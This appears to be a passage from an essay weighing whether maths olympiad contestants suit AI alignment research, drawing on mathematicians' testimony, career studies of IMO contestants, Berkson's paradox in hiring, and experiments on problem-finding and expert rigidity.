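In the profile *The Singular Mind of Terry Tao*, Cook (2015) reports that Tao no longer thinks his younger self was really doing mathematics. Tao compared his early experience to knowing music only through practising scales. The comparison still leaves a role for early training, since most musicians do need scales.

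### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Mathematicians also distinguish problem-solvers from theorisers, a contrast that is easy to confuse with the one between contests and research. Gian-Carlo Rota wrote about it, and Gowers later took up a similar division in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. Roughly, some mathematicians want to understand mathematics so that they can solve problems, and others solve problems so that they can understand mathematics.

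Problem-solvers and theory-builders both do research, and neither group is guaranteed that its questions have answers. A problem-solver in this sense may also be very good at finding problems. Paul Erdős, the usual example of a problem-solver, posed hundreds of problems that kept other mathematicians busy for decades. So if contests produce more problem-solvers than theory-builders, it doesn't follow that those problem-solvers can only work on problems other people give them.

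Grothendieck was an extreme theory-builder, and some of his disappointment with his peers may reflect how theory-builders see problem-solvers. Thurston also leaned toward theory-building in a 2010 answer to a discouraged student, which the American Mathematical Society reprinted beside Tao's article. He wrote that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters mainly for the mathematics people developed in trying to prove it. Agent foundations resembles theory-building because it searches for definitions. A problem-solver like Erdős might have little patience for it but still be valuable to a team that needs sharp questions about the models it already has.

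### Tsimerman's reply

The most prominent defence of contests came this summer from Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in July. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) contrasts his view with the common objection that contest problems are sure to have answers. He says contests teach people to "sit with one problem for many hours, even though you're almost certainly stuck," and that this is clearly research.

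His early life fits this description. At twelve he got most of the five problems in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad wrong. Afterwards he worked for hours at a blackboard at the University of Toronto until he solved one of the geometry problems. He then practised olympiad problems for five hours a day instead of doing his homework. He won a gold medal at the 2003 IMO, solving four of the six problems, and another in 2004 with a perfect score. He then retired from contests, since any further result could only spoil his record.

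Tsimerman found research harder to get into. In 2006 he began graduate school at Princeton under Peter Sarnak, and after eight months of reading theory he felt so overwhelmed that he pleaded for a concrete problem. Sarnak gave him one, which became Tsimerman's first paper. The problems after that were all hard. Tsimerman would work on one for a few months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and hand him another. According to Quanta Magazine, Sarnak wanted him to learn what makes hard problems hard, which Sarnak thinks people learn best by failing and trying again.

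One of Sarnak's suggestions was the André–Oort conjecture. Very roughly, it holds that if a geometric region contains many points with a special arithmetic property, there must be a geometric reason. Tsimerman proved an important special case in his dissertation. In 2021, he, Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar posted a proof of the full conjecture.

Contests may have given Tsimerman persistence, but his adviser supplied many of the questions. Tsimerman noticed this, and after graduate school he wanted to prove that he could set his own agenda. He looked for areas where his existing tools would give him an edge over established researchers. He settled on a conjecture Philip Griffiths made in the 1970s, and proved it in 2018 with Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe. The proof introduced a general method for showing that certain spaces have a hidden algebraic structure. Sarnak now calls him both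 a problem solver and a theory builder.

That was fourteen years after his last IMO, and Griffiths had already stated the conjecture. In Root-Bernstein's terms, Tsimerman had shown that he could find a problem, but not that he could invent one. His case suggests that a medallist can learn problem-finding, given years and a very good adviser, but it can't show how many others would have done so.

Tsimerman and Tao seem to disagree about patience, but both could be right. Tao was warning people to whom solutions come easily, while Tsimerman failed at his first olympiad and had to work for his medals. A recruiter can't tell from a medal whether it came easily. Wiles told Plus, a mathematics magazine, that mathematicians find their subject as hard as anyone does and have simply built up resistance to setbacks. If so, how often a contestant got stuck on the way to the medal matters a good deal.

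Tsimerman announced after winning the medal that he would leave Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He is moving partly because he expects AI to overtake mathematicians soon. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the hire to making Lionel Messi a project manager.

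Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman sees a role for mathematicians in understanding how systems of AI agents behave and in proving that they won't act in unintended ways. He is very well prepared for this work if someone can state such guarantees precisely. But he most loves being the first to solve hard problems, which may be a poor fit for a field that has not yet agreed on its problems and methods. It is far too early to treat his move as evidence either way.

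### Chen's reply

In an essay that came before *Lessons from math olympiads*, the olympiad coach Chen writes that the statement "math olympiads are very different from math research" is true, but that he wishes people would stop saying it. He points out that nobody feels the need to tell a ping-pong champion that table tennis isn't tennis. People say the equivalent to olympiad medallists, he argues, because researchers have claimed the word "math" for themselves, which makes contests look like a junior version of research. In his experience, people use the remark to belittle medallists or to promote research careers. He suspects that some medallists go into research mainly because it is called "math", and decide that they were never good at math if they don't like what they find.

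Some readers objected that the remark helps students whose parents steer them away from mathematics because of low contest scores, and Chen conceded this. Another reader said olympiad circles have harmful slogans of their own, such as that only olympiad people are the real thing and that the only good use of a mind is to solve hard technical problems. Chen agreed that his community tends to isolate itself and to undervalue everything except hard technical problems.

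That concession may matter more for alignment than the essay's main argument. Someone who brings this attitude into the field may see deciding what the problem is as soft work and leave it to others. The attitude would come from the people contestants spend time with rather than from the exams, so it might be easier to correct.

The ping-pong analogy gives recruiters no reason to favour medallists either. Chen can accept that, since he says the biggest benefits of contests have nothing to do with mathematics.

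### How far to trust the witnesses

These mathematicians' accounts are good evidence of what contests and research are like. Hardy, Tao, Khovanova and Tsimerman have done both, and even the defenders of contests don't claim that research problems come with guaranteed answers. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how often medallists succeed in research.

Thurston said that some of the best contest performers become good mathematicians, while many top mathematicians were not so good at contests. This could be true even if contest winners were far more likely than other students to become top mathematicians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 contest winners become top mathematicians, and 300 out of 100,000 other mathematics students do. Three quarters of the top mathematicians were then not contest winners, but a winner is more than thirty times as likely as another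 student to become one.

One commenter on *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* similarly objected that contests predict success in research better than anything else available at that age, and that speeches meant to encourage low scorers aren't written for accuracy. The compiler of the quotations replied that a leading mathematician with a good record as an adviser could predict better by talking with the students for a few hours. Neither gave any figures on contests. The commenter's claim can be tested against career records, but testing the compiler's would require an experiment that nobody seems to have run.

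The mathematicians quoted are also mostly people who did well. A medallist who left research after two miserable years is unlikely to address the IMO, and someone who gave up mathematics because of low scores will not write about it as a mathematician. O'Neil could tell her story because she stayed in mathematics. The collection itself is biased because its compiler was looking for quotations to show that contests are misleading, which partly explains why they agree.

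All of them are also talking about mathematics. When Tsimerman came back to Sarnak after a few months with no results, both of them knew he had none. In alignment, it is often harder to tell whether work has produced a result.

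## What became of olympiad contestants

The commenter who called contests the best predictor of research success at that age gave no figures. Economists have collected some by looking up what everyone on the full list of contestants did later, so their figures include people who gave up mathematics.

### The contestants of 1981 to 2000

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, took the names of everyone who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 from the contest's official website. They counted each person once, at their last appearance, for a total of 4,710 people. They then searched for these people in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians with their doctorates and advisers, and in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index of papers and citations. They also checked the lists of Fields medallists and of speakers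 at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), since an invitation to speak there is an honour that doesn't depend on counting papers. They counted papers and citations up to 2015, so even the last contestants had fifteen years to publish and be cited.

About 22 percent of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, a third of them at a top-ten university. Agarwal and Gaule also searched by hand for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Of those from high-income countries, 26 percent worked in academic mathematics, 11 percent elsewhere in academia and 19 percent in industry. They could not determine the jobs of the rest, more than 40 percent, from online profiles.

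They then asked whether contestants with higher scores went further. The average score in this group was 16 out of 42. The comparison controls for the year and the contestant's country, so it doesn't simply reflect some countries having both better teams and better universities.

| Outcome | All contestants | Change with each extra IMO point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
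| Mathematics papers | about 3 each | +2.6% |
| Citations | about 34 each | +4.3% |
| Speaker at the ICM | 1% | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

In the last row, ten extra points add 0.3 percentage points to a contestant's chance of winning a Fields Medal, which is more than the average contestant's total chance. Points on the harder problems also predicted later achievements better than points on the easier ones, which is some evidence against the idea that contests only pick out people who are quick at routine work.

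An IMO score does not determine a contestant's career. Among people with the same score, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries, published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and better-paid work may draw people away from research, but contestants there may also care less about mathematics for its own sake and more about getting into a good university.

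### Medallists and other mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants with people who never went to the IMO. They compared the 520 bronze and silver medallists and 145 gold medallists in their sample who had mathematics doctorates with about 89,000 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010, including roughly 9,000 from the top ten universities.

The medallists published more than either group and received more citations, and the gold medallists did best. The gap was much wider for exceptional achievements. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten university.

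The figure of fifty is rough because Fields medallists are rare. Only about nine or ten of the 4,710 contestants won the medal, and with 145 people in the gold group, one Fields medallist more or fewer would change its rate by 0.7 percentage points. The Fields Medal also goes only to people aged 40 or younger, which may favour those who showed promise early. But the olympiad medallists also did better on papers, citations and ICM invitations, so the wider pattern doesn't depend on the Fields Medal alone.

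None of this shows that contests made anyone a better mathematician. Students who win medals may have been heading for research anyway, or the medal itself may have helped their careers. Agarwal and Gaule tested the second possibility by comparing contestants who just reached a medal threshold with those who just missed it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so if the medal itself helped, those who got it should have done noticeably better. The comparison showed no sign that a higher medal made a doctorate more likely.

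The test does not measure the effect of the years of practice that people on both sides of the line had put in. The best way to study training is a randomised trial, and there is now one. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, randomly assigned 620 students from 44 countries to either an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics or independent study with equivalent materials. Assignment to the course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations. About half of the students assigned to it barely took part, and the estimated gain for those who engaged fully was 0.66 standard deviations. Students from the course who later reached the IMO also did better on its combinatorics problems. So teaching can improve contest skill, but nobody knows yet whether the course will make any of these students better at research.

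### The other science olympiads

Alignment also draws on people from programming and physics contests, and their records are less impressive. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) followed contestants from the international olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They listed 126 major scientific awards, including the Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award, and matched the winners from 2010 to 2023 against the olympiads' published results.

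Former contestants had won 107 of 2,124 prizes, or 5 percent, and IMO contestants won 82 percent of those. Most of the IMO contestants' prizes were in mathematics, but they also won 11 in other fields, more than informatics contestants (10) or physics contestants (9) won in all fields. Chemistry contestants won one and biology contestants none.

About one IMO gold medallist in 56 had won a prize on the list. Of the ten leading universities in the comparison, Caltech had the highest rate, with one former undergraduate in 862. IMO gold medallists won prizes at 70 times the average rate for the ten universities, and informatics gold medallists at about 17 times that rate.

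Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) give higher headline figures in a September 2025 version of the paper. They report that Olympiad medallists account for 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes, and that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists go on to win one.

The comparison with universities somewhat favours the medallists. Around fifty students a year win gold at the IMO, out of all the school students in the world who enter the national contests, whereas a university's alumni include everyone who studied any subject there. A fairer comparison would be with the fifty best mathematics students at those ten universities each year, and it would probably show a smaller gap. Agarwal and Gaule are both affiliated with the Global Talent Fund, which published the 2025 version, so they have some stake in showing that early talent can be found.

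According to the 2024 draft, 58 percent of the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads in 2000 earned a doctorate in any subject, compared with about 1 percent of Americans. The share was about two thirds in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but 48 percent in biology and 46 percent in informatics. Agarwal and colleagues offer several guesses about why the mathematics olympiad predicts prizes best. One is that it has the longest tradition and needs only pen and paper, so its winners come from a larger pool.

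Olympiads miss some gifted students who dislike competing, live where there are few contests, or can't afford the fees. Fewer than one IMO contestant in ten has been a woman.

### Why some contestants leave research

For *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*, Jung and Lee interviewed fifteen people who had represented Australia at the IMO. Five were academics, five worked in technology, three were doctors and two worked in finance. Seven, including two of those in technology, had doctorates in mathematics.

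Those who had not become researchers mentioned doubts about their ability, the effort and long timeframes of research, and a feeling that they wouldn't fit in. They also tended to want immediate, practical results that others could see. The academics were more content to advance their field and leave any wider benefit to the distant future. They said their problems were now larger and more complex, and that they had to develop the problems themselves as well as solve them.

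This is the difference between presented and created problems, as former contestants experienced it. It may also affect who stays in research. If people who dislike slow and uncertain work choose to leave research, the contestants who remain will be better suited to it than contestants in general. A recruiter can therefore better judge whether a medallist is suited to research after the medallist has done a few years of it than straight out of school.

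The sample is tiny, though, and covers one country and only people who had finished their studies and had jobs. Wanting visible results also isn't clearly a bad trait for alignment research, since some of that work gives quick results.

### Norvig's remark about programming contests

The best-known evidence against contest winners comes from Google. Peter Norvig, then its director of research, gave a lecture called *How Computers Learn* in Vienna on 26 March 2015 (Vitt, *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2015*, 2015). While answering questions, he said that Google had applied machine learning to its own hiring and that, to his surprise, winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berksons paradox*, 2015). According to the programming blog catonmat, which posted the clip, he explained that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while the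 job rewards people who are more reflective and make sure things are right.

Bartholomew Furrow, who used to lead engineering for Google's programming contest, Code Jam, explains where the remark came from in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). He writes that a team at Google built a model in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees predicted good performance, and that the feature for programming contests got a negative score.

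That feature recorded only whether someone had taken part, so the winner of a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost an uncompetitive regional round and listed it on their CV. The scores for single features were also hard to interpret. Furrow had once worked on a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, and it gave a negative score to the feature for a user and an advertiser both being in Germany. This was probably because another feature, for a German user seeing a German word, already accounted for the effect. Furrow has a stake, since a good Code Jam result got him his internship, and he admits that part of his account is hearsay, but his objections don't depend on who makes them.

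Norvig later seems to have withdrawn the claim. In an archived thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a commenter apologises for causing confusion and explains that the correlation appeared in a small initial data set but went away with more data. The archived copy shows no usernames, but a reply identifies the commenter as Norvig. The commenter adds that if you collect data on many rare events, some will show a spurious correlation "about which you can make up a story." Another reader remembered hearing the original claim from Norvig in person in 2011 and had been repeating it since.

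### How hiring can create the pattern

Suppose the correlation had survived. It would still have told Google very little about contests, because everyone in the data had already been hired.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, half are strong at contests and half are good at choosing problems. The two traits are independent, so 25 people have each combination. An employer hires everyone who has at least one of the strengths.

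| | Chooses problems well | Chooses problems poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at contests | 25 hired | 25 hired |
| Weak at contests | 25 hired | 25 rejected |

Exactly half of the applicants in each group chose problems well. Among those hired, 25 of the 50 contest-strong people do, compared with all 25 of the contest-weak people, who wouldn't have got in otherwise. A manager who sees only the people hired may conclude that contests harm judgement, even though the difference comes from how they were selected.

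The pattern can appear even when contest skill predicts good problem choice among applicants. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 35 have both strengths, 35 have neither, 15 have only contest skill, and 15 are only good at choosing problems. Then 70 percent of the contest-strong applicants choose problems well, against 30 percent of the contest-weak. Among those hired under the same rule, the figures are 70 percent and 100 percent. Judging from the hires, the manager would wrongly conclude that contest skill is a bad sign, and would turn away the better applicants by acting on it.

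This selection effect is known as Berkson's paradox. It also arises when employers weigh strengths against each other, as real employers do, instead of applying such a crude rule. In *Berksons paradox*, a university scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job performance, and admits those whose scores total at least 150. An admitted student with 60 for contests must have at least 90 for job performance, while one with 100 for contests may have only 50.

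The programmer Erik Bernhardsson simulated hiring in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015). He assumed a slight positive correlation between contest skill and what matters for the job. Among the people hired, the correlation was still almost 0.2 when the simulated company hired perfectly, but it became negative when the company gave contests too much weight. He advised giving contests less weight, but still some. Furrow thinks Google did give them too much weight in the early 2000s.

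Norvig had already described a similar pattern in an interview for the 2009 book *Coders at Work*, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. He said that one of the best signs of later success at Google was getting the worst possible score from one of the interviewers. Presumably, someone hired despite such a score had impressed the company very much in some other way.

The catonmat post agreed with Norvig's original remark and said that competitive programmers had always been the worst of the dozens of developers its writer had worked with. Those developers had also all been hired, so hiring criteria could explain the pattern. Impressions within alignment need the same caution. If an organisation hires some people for their medals and others for their published ideas about alignment, the medallists will probably look weaker at finding problems, whether or not contests affect that skill.

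Hiring could have produced Google's result in this way, but that doesn't mean it did, and Norvig himself later attributed the result to chance. By the same reasoning, if mathematics departments admit some students for their medals and others for different strengths, selection should make IMO medallists look worse among people with doctorates. Agarwal and Gaule found the opposite, which makes their result more convincing.

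### Early stars and late ones

A much larger body of evidence appears to point the other way from the olympiad studies. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 data sets on nearly 35,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, chess players, composers and athletes. They concluded that nearly 90 percent of early stars and adult stars are different people. Among adults at the highest levels, the best performers had tended to do worse when young, and had practised less in their own discipline and more in others.

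The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence against early promise than it sounds. In sport, 82 percent of international-level juniors never reach that level as adults, and 72 percent of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. For every 100 such juniors, 18 succeed as adults. Those 18 are 28 percent of the international-level adults, so there are about 64 such adults. That makes 146 different people, of whom 18, or 12 percent, appear in both groups. As with Thurston's remark about top mathematicians, a small overlap doesn't make early success a bad sign. In the 2024 draft, a gold medallist was far more likely than anybody else to win a mathematics prize, even though about 87 percent of the prizes went to people who had never been to the IMO.

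The negative relationship among the very best may also be a selection effect. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on a Danish blog, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. An adult who reached the top without early success must have had some other advantage, like the people with weak contest results in the hiring example. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* raises the same concern about expertise research in general.

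Despite this objection, Güllich and colleagues may still be right that broad early practice helps people reach the very top. If so, a teenager who does only olympiad problems could be missing that benefit. The review's data can't settle the question, for the same reason that Google's couldn't.

### What career records leave out

The olympiad studies count papers, citations and prizes, and these measures depend on a field mostly agreeing about what good work is. In a preparadigmatic field, a widely cited paper may show only that many people are working on the same thing, and the streetlighting Wentworth complains about could earn many citations.

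The counts also don't distinguish people who find problems from people who solve them. A paper counts the same whether its author thought of the question or, like Tsimerman early on, got it from an adviser. Agarwal and Gaule point out that mathematical research includes forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems, but their data don't measure these separately. Someone who wins a Fields Medal almost certainly has good taste in problems, so the records are evidence against the idea that contest training generally ruins it. They don't show how much of the medallists' advantage comes from taste and how much from problem-solving ability.

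This evidence contains almost no information about contestants who left mathematics. A former contestant who wrote an important paper on AI safety and nothing in mathematics could appear in the 2020 data as someone with no doctorate and no publications. The people in that sample competed between 1981 and 2000, and hardly any of them could have chosen alignment as a first career because the field barely existed when they started work.

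A direct study of the question would follow everyone who had tried alignment research, with or without contest records, for ten or fifteen years. Compiling the list would be tedious but possible, and deciding who had succeeded would be harder.

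## Experiments on finding and framing problems

Career records can't separate finding problems from solving them. Psychologists have tried to separate the two in experiments, where they can watch someone choose what to work on before they start solving it. The results bear on step 2 of the case against contest skill, which says the two abilities are largely distinct, and on the further premise that practice at solving does harm.

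### The art students and the 27 objects

Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints the 1971 paper in which he and Getzels reported their experiment at a leading Chicago art school. They asked 31 male third- and fourth-year students to draw a still life. A table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a polished gear shift. Each student came in alone, moved whichever objects he liked to a second table, arranged them, and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. According to the paper, there was no time limit, but The MIT Press Reader describes a one-hour deadline.

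To turn problem-finding into something an observer could count, the two researchers scored what each student did before he began to draw:

- how many of the 27 objects he handled
- how unusual his chosen objects were, judged by how few other students chose them
- how closely he examined the objects, with 1 point for simply moving them across, 2 for holding one up or feeling its texture, 3 for experimenting with one (looking through the prism, for example), and 5 for doing both

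Every student got one point, plus another for each measure on which he was above the median, so the combined score ran from 1 to 4. Five well-known artists and critics then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value without knowing who had drawn it. The table gives the correlations between the scores and two of the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

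| Before drawing | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects handled | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Unusualness of the objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Closeness of examination | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Combined score | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that judges rated as more original, but not much better crafted. If craftsmanship reflects the ability to carry out a task once it has been decided, this is evidence that researchers can measure problem-finding separately from skill.

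The evidence is thin, though. With only 31 students, the observed correlation of 0.54 could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. The judges also agreed only weakly with one another, partly because one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. They thought artists normally do this exploration in their heads, and that the experiment had made it visible.

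In his later summary of the study, Csikszentmihalyi says the experts preferred students' drawings that ended up looking nothing like the way they began over those that were recognisable from the first strokes. In the 1971 figures, however, how late a drawing's final structure appeared had almost no relationship with its originality (0.08). Originality was strongly related to how much the student transformed the arrangement while drawing it, by moving objects around the page or adding things that weren't there (0.61). Keeping a question open for a long time did not seem to help in itself, which is a reason for caution about praising researchers for staying confused.

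### Five and eighteen years later

Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, sales and jobs. According to The MIT Press Reader, those who had worked in a problem-finding style at school were far more successful. Of the 11 students who had shown the least problem-finding, eight had left art altogether.

This is an impressive result for a score based on a single drawing. But the group was very small, and the art world of the time may have rewarded the same originality that the judges favored. The 1971 paper acknowledges that exploring before drawing might not lead to success in a culture that valued originality less.

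The results were more mixed after eighteen years. Csikszentmihalyi recalls that some of the most promising young artists were working in real estate, teaching or remodelling old houses, and that one was a plumbing contractor. The women in the wider study had done better than the men on its creativity tests and in their teachers' ratings of artistic promise, but none of them was now exhibiting or known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that nobody can explain creative success by studying the person alone, because the experts in a field decide which work counts as creative.

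If Yudkowsky is right that few people in the field can recognise good work, that conclusion is awkward for anyone hoping to use a test to recruit problem-finders into alignment.

### How closely problem-finding goes with creativity

Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, combined 40 studies covering 6,649 people from childhood to adulthood. The average correlation between problem-finding and creativity was 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half for problem-finding are also in the top half for creativity, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated and about 68 at the art students' correlation of 0.54.

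The correlation varied widely between studies. It depended on the participants' age, the subject of the problems and how the researchers measured divergent thinking, which is the ability to produce many or unusual answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. Divergent thinking tests give people the question, so they measure creativity on presented problems. Abdulla and colleagues call for new measures that use ill-defined problems.

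More importantly, step 2 is about the relationship between finding problems and solving them, while this correlation is between problem-finding and creativity test scores. A weak correlation here is compatible with a strong link between problem-finding and olympiad scores, or with no link at all.

Testing the relationship in mathematics means asking people to write problems as well as solve them. In one AMC problem, 13 squares of a 6-by-6 grid are silver and the other 23 are gold, and the grid is folded in half so that the squares meet in 18 pairs. Contestants must find the sum of the least and greatest possible numbers of gold-on-gold pairs. If all the silver squares land in different pairs, 5 pairs are entirely gold. If as many silver squares as possible land on each other, they take up only 7 pairs and leave 11, so the answer is 16. In a problem-posing task, students would get the grid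 and the fold without the question, and would have to decide what was worth asking.

A strong contestant would probably write better questions than a weak one, because it takes some skill to see which questions are trivial and which are hopeless. That result would be evidence against the idea that solving problems and finding them are entirely separate abilities. But the difference could also come from knowing more mathematics, so a fair test would compare contestants with students who know just as much and have never competed. The task would still be easier than finding a research problem, because the experimenter has already chosen a situation with good questions in it.

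Csikszentmihalyi made a similar objection in a debate with Herbert Simon, who doubted that problem-finding was anything special. By Csikszentmihalyi's account, Simon had a program that, given the right information, could reproduce in minutes discoveries that had taken scientists years, including the elliptical orbits of the planets. Simon concluded that creativity was just fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to work out which information mattered, while Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one by giving his program both the information and the method.

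The objection partly applies to Csikszentmihalyi's own experiment. His students chose among 27 objects he had picked, for a still life he had assigned. Any experiment short enough to run in a laboratory will probably have to narrow the choice similarly, so laboratory results are likely to understate how different research is from contests.

### Water jars

Practice at solving problems can also hide a better approach. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice:

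127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people several puzzles that could be solved by the same method, then asked them to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80 percent of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve. An example would be jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25, where 28 − 3 gives 25 but the old method gives 42. Of those who had done the practice puzzles, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of a group that had skipped the practice. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

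The long method kept giving right answers, so nobody had a reason to look for another. Contestants are in a similar position when they have a complete proof and another problem waiting. But Luchins's practice puzzles could all be solved the same way, whereas people who set contests try hard to avoid repeating ideas. The effect is therefore a better warning against drilling one technique from a book than against contests in general. His participants were also beginners who had solved about five puzzles, so their results show little about people with years of training.

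### Chess masters

To study people with years of training, Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position that White could win in five moves with a smothered mate, a famous trick in which White gives up the queen so that one of Black's own pieces blocks the king's escape. A less familiar checkmate took only three moves. The players knew they were looking for the shortest win and had as long as they liked.

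Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, as did half the International Masters, the next rank down. Only 18 percent of Masters found it, and none of the Candidate Masters did, though they were still about three standard deviations better than the average rated player. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had failed now found the three-move win, so they already had the necessary knowledge.

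To measure the effect, the researchers gave weaker players the altered position, which had no smothered mate. Candidate Masters who saw the position with the smothered mate had done no better than average players who saw it without. Seeing a familiar solution lowered the stronger players' performance by the equivalent of about three standard deviations of skill.

Players who missed the shorter win had searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, about as long as those who found it, so search time doesn't explain who succeeded. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) reported from later work on eye movements that a player's first idea draws attention towards whatever fits it, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes players who refused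 to believe that the quicker win had been available in the first position. Twelve strong players who had seen both solutions also misjudged the effect, guessing that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

A researcher who has looked for a better framing of a problem and found none should therefore not be very confident that none exists. People are poor at noticing when their first idea is still influencing them, so a search that feels open-minded may not be.

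In another experiment, the researchers used ordinary tactical positions and simply asked players for the best move. International Masters and grandmasters together found it 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent. Some of the best players saw the better move at once, without first having to set aside the familiar one.

The last experiment tested a different kind of rigidity. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a small difference ruled it out. A third position kept that difference, but other changes made the plan work again. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. Only four, all grandmasters, saw that it worked. Researchers can make the same mistake if they dismiss an approach that failed years ago without checking whether the reason it failed still holds.

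The more expert players were more flexible in all three experiments. This is evidence against the idea that years of practice make people rigid, at least within the activity they practised. It doesn't prove that practice made the grandmasters flexible, since players who were more flexible to begin with may have been more likely to become grandmasters.

### What olympiad contestants find interesting

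Unlike these studies, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked contest-trained people what makes a mathematical problem worth attention. They had 48 contestants at the 2024 IMO rate how interesting and how difficult four problems were. One was the first problem from that year's contest, and the others came from lists of candidate problems for past IMOs.

The contestants' three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that its solution was elegant. An alignment problem may have none of these features. The diamond problem, for example, takes a long report to state and may have no solution. If contestants bring this taste to alignment, they may be drawn to the parts that can be stated neatly, which is one form of the streetlighting that Wentworth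 complains about.

The survey is weak evidence that they will, because the contestants were explaining why they liked olympiad problems. The IMO favours problems that need no advanced theory, so it's unsurprising that contestants mentioned this. Someone can admire short puzzles and still want to spend a career on messier problems. When the researchers asked the contestants how much each criterion mattered in general, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The contestants don't all seem to share one taste, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that recruiting medallists would fill alignment with people who think alike.

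The same study asked 63 people from a crowdsourcing site to rate easier problems, taken from the AMC contests or adapted from them. One was the folded grid, which some participants saw in a simpler version that asked only for the least number of gold-on-gold pairs. The olympiad contestants rated different problems, so the results can't show whether they judge problems better than other people do. Most of the IMO problems also got only one or two ratings, too few to tell whether contestants agreed about them.

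Mishra and colleagues also gave the problems to 12 language models. Each model's average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in how interesting the crowd workers found the problems. When the crowd workers were split randomly in half, one half's ratings accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted the average opinion about as well as other people did. Most models reproduced the spread of opinion poorly. When the researchers asked a model 50 times how much a given criterion mattered, it usually gave only one or two different answers.

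Rating other people's problems is closer to problem finding, in Root-Bernstein's sense, than to problem invention. Even problem finding requires more than interest, because a researcher must also judge whether an answer would matter.

### Minutes and months

The chess players gave up on a better move within seconds, and most of the other tasks took minutes or perhaps an hour or two. An alignment researcher can sleep on a problem and talk to colleagues who started from a different idea, which should weaken the effect of the researcher's own first idea. But a researcher who has spent six months on an approach has much more reason to defend it than a chess player has to defend a move. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show which of these differences matters more.

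The stuck chess players found the better move as soon as the researchers made the familiar one impossible. The breaker in ARC's game similarly forces the builder to look elsewhere, which may help even a builder who already has the knowledge to do better. A team without a breaker could get some of the same benefit by asking its members what they would try if their favourite method were unavailable.

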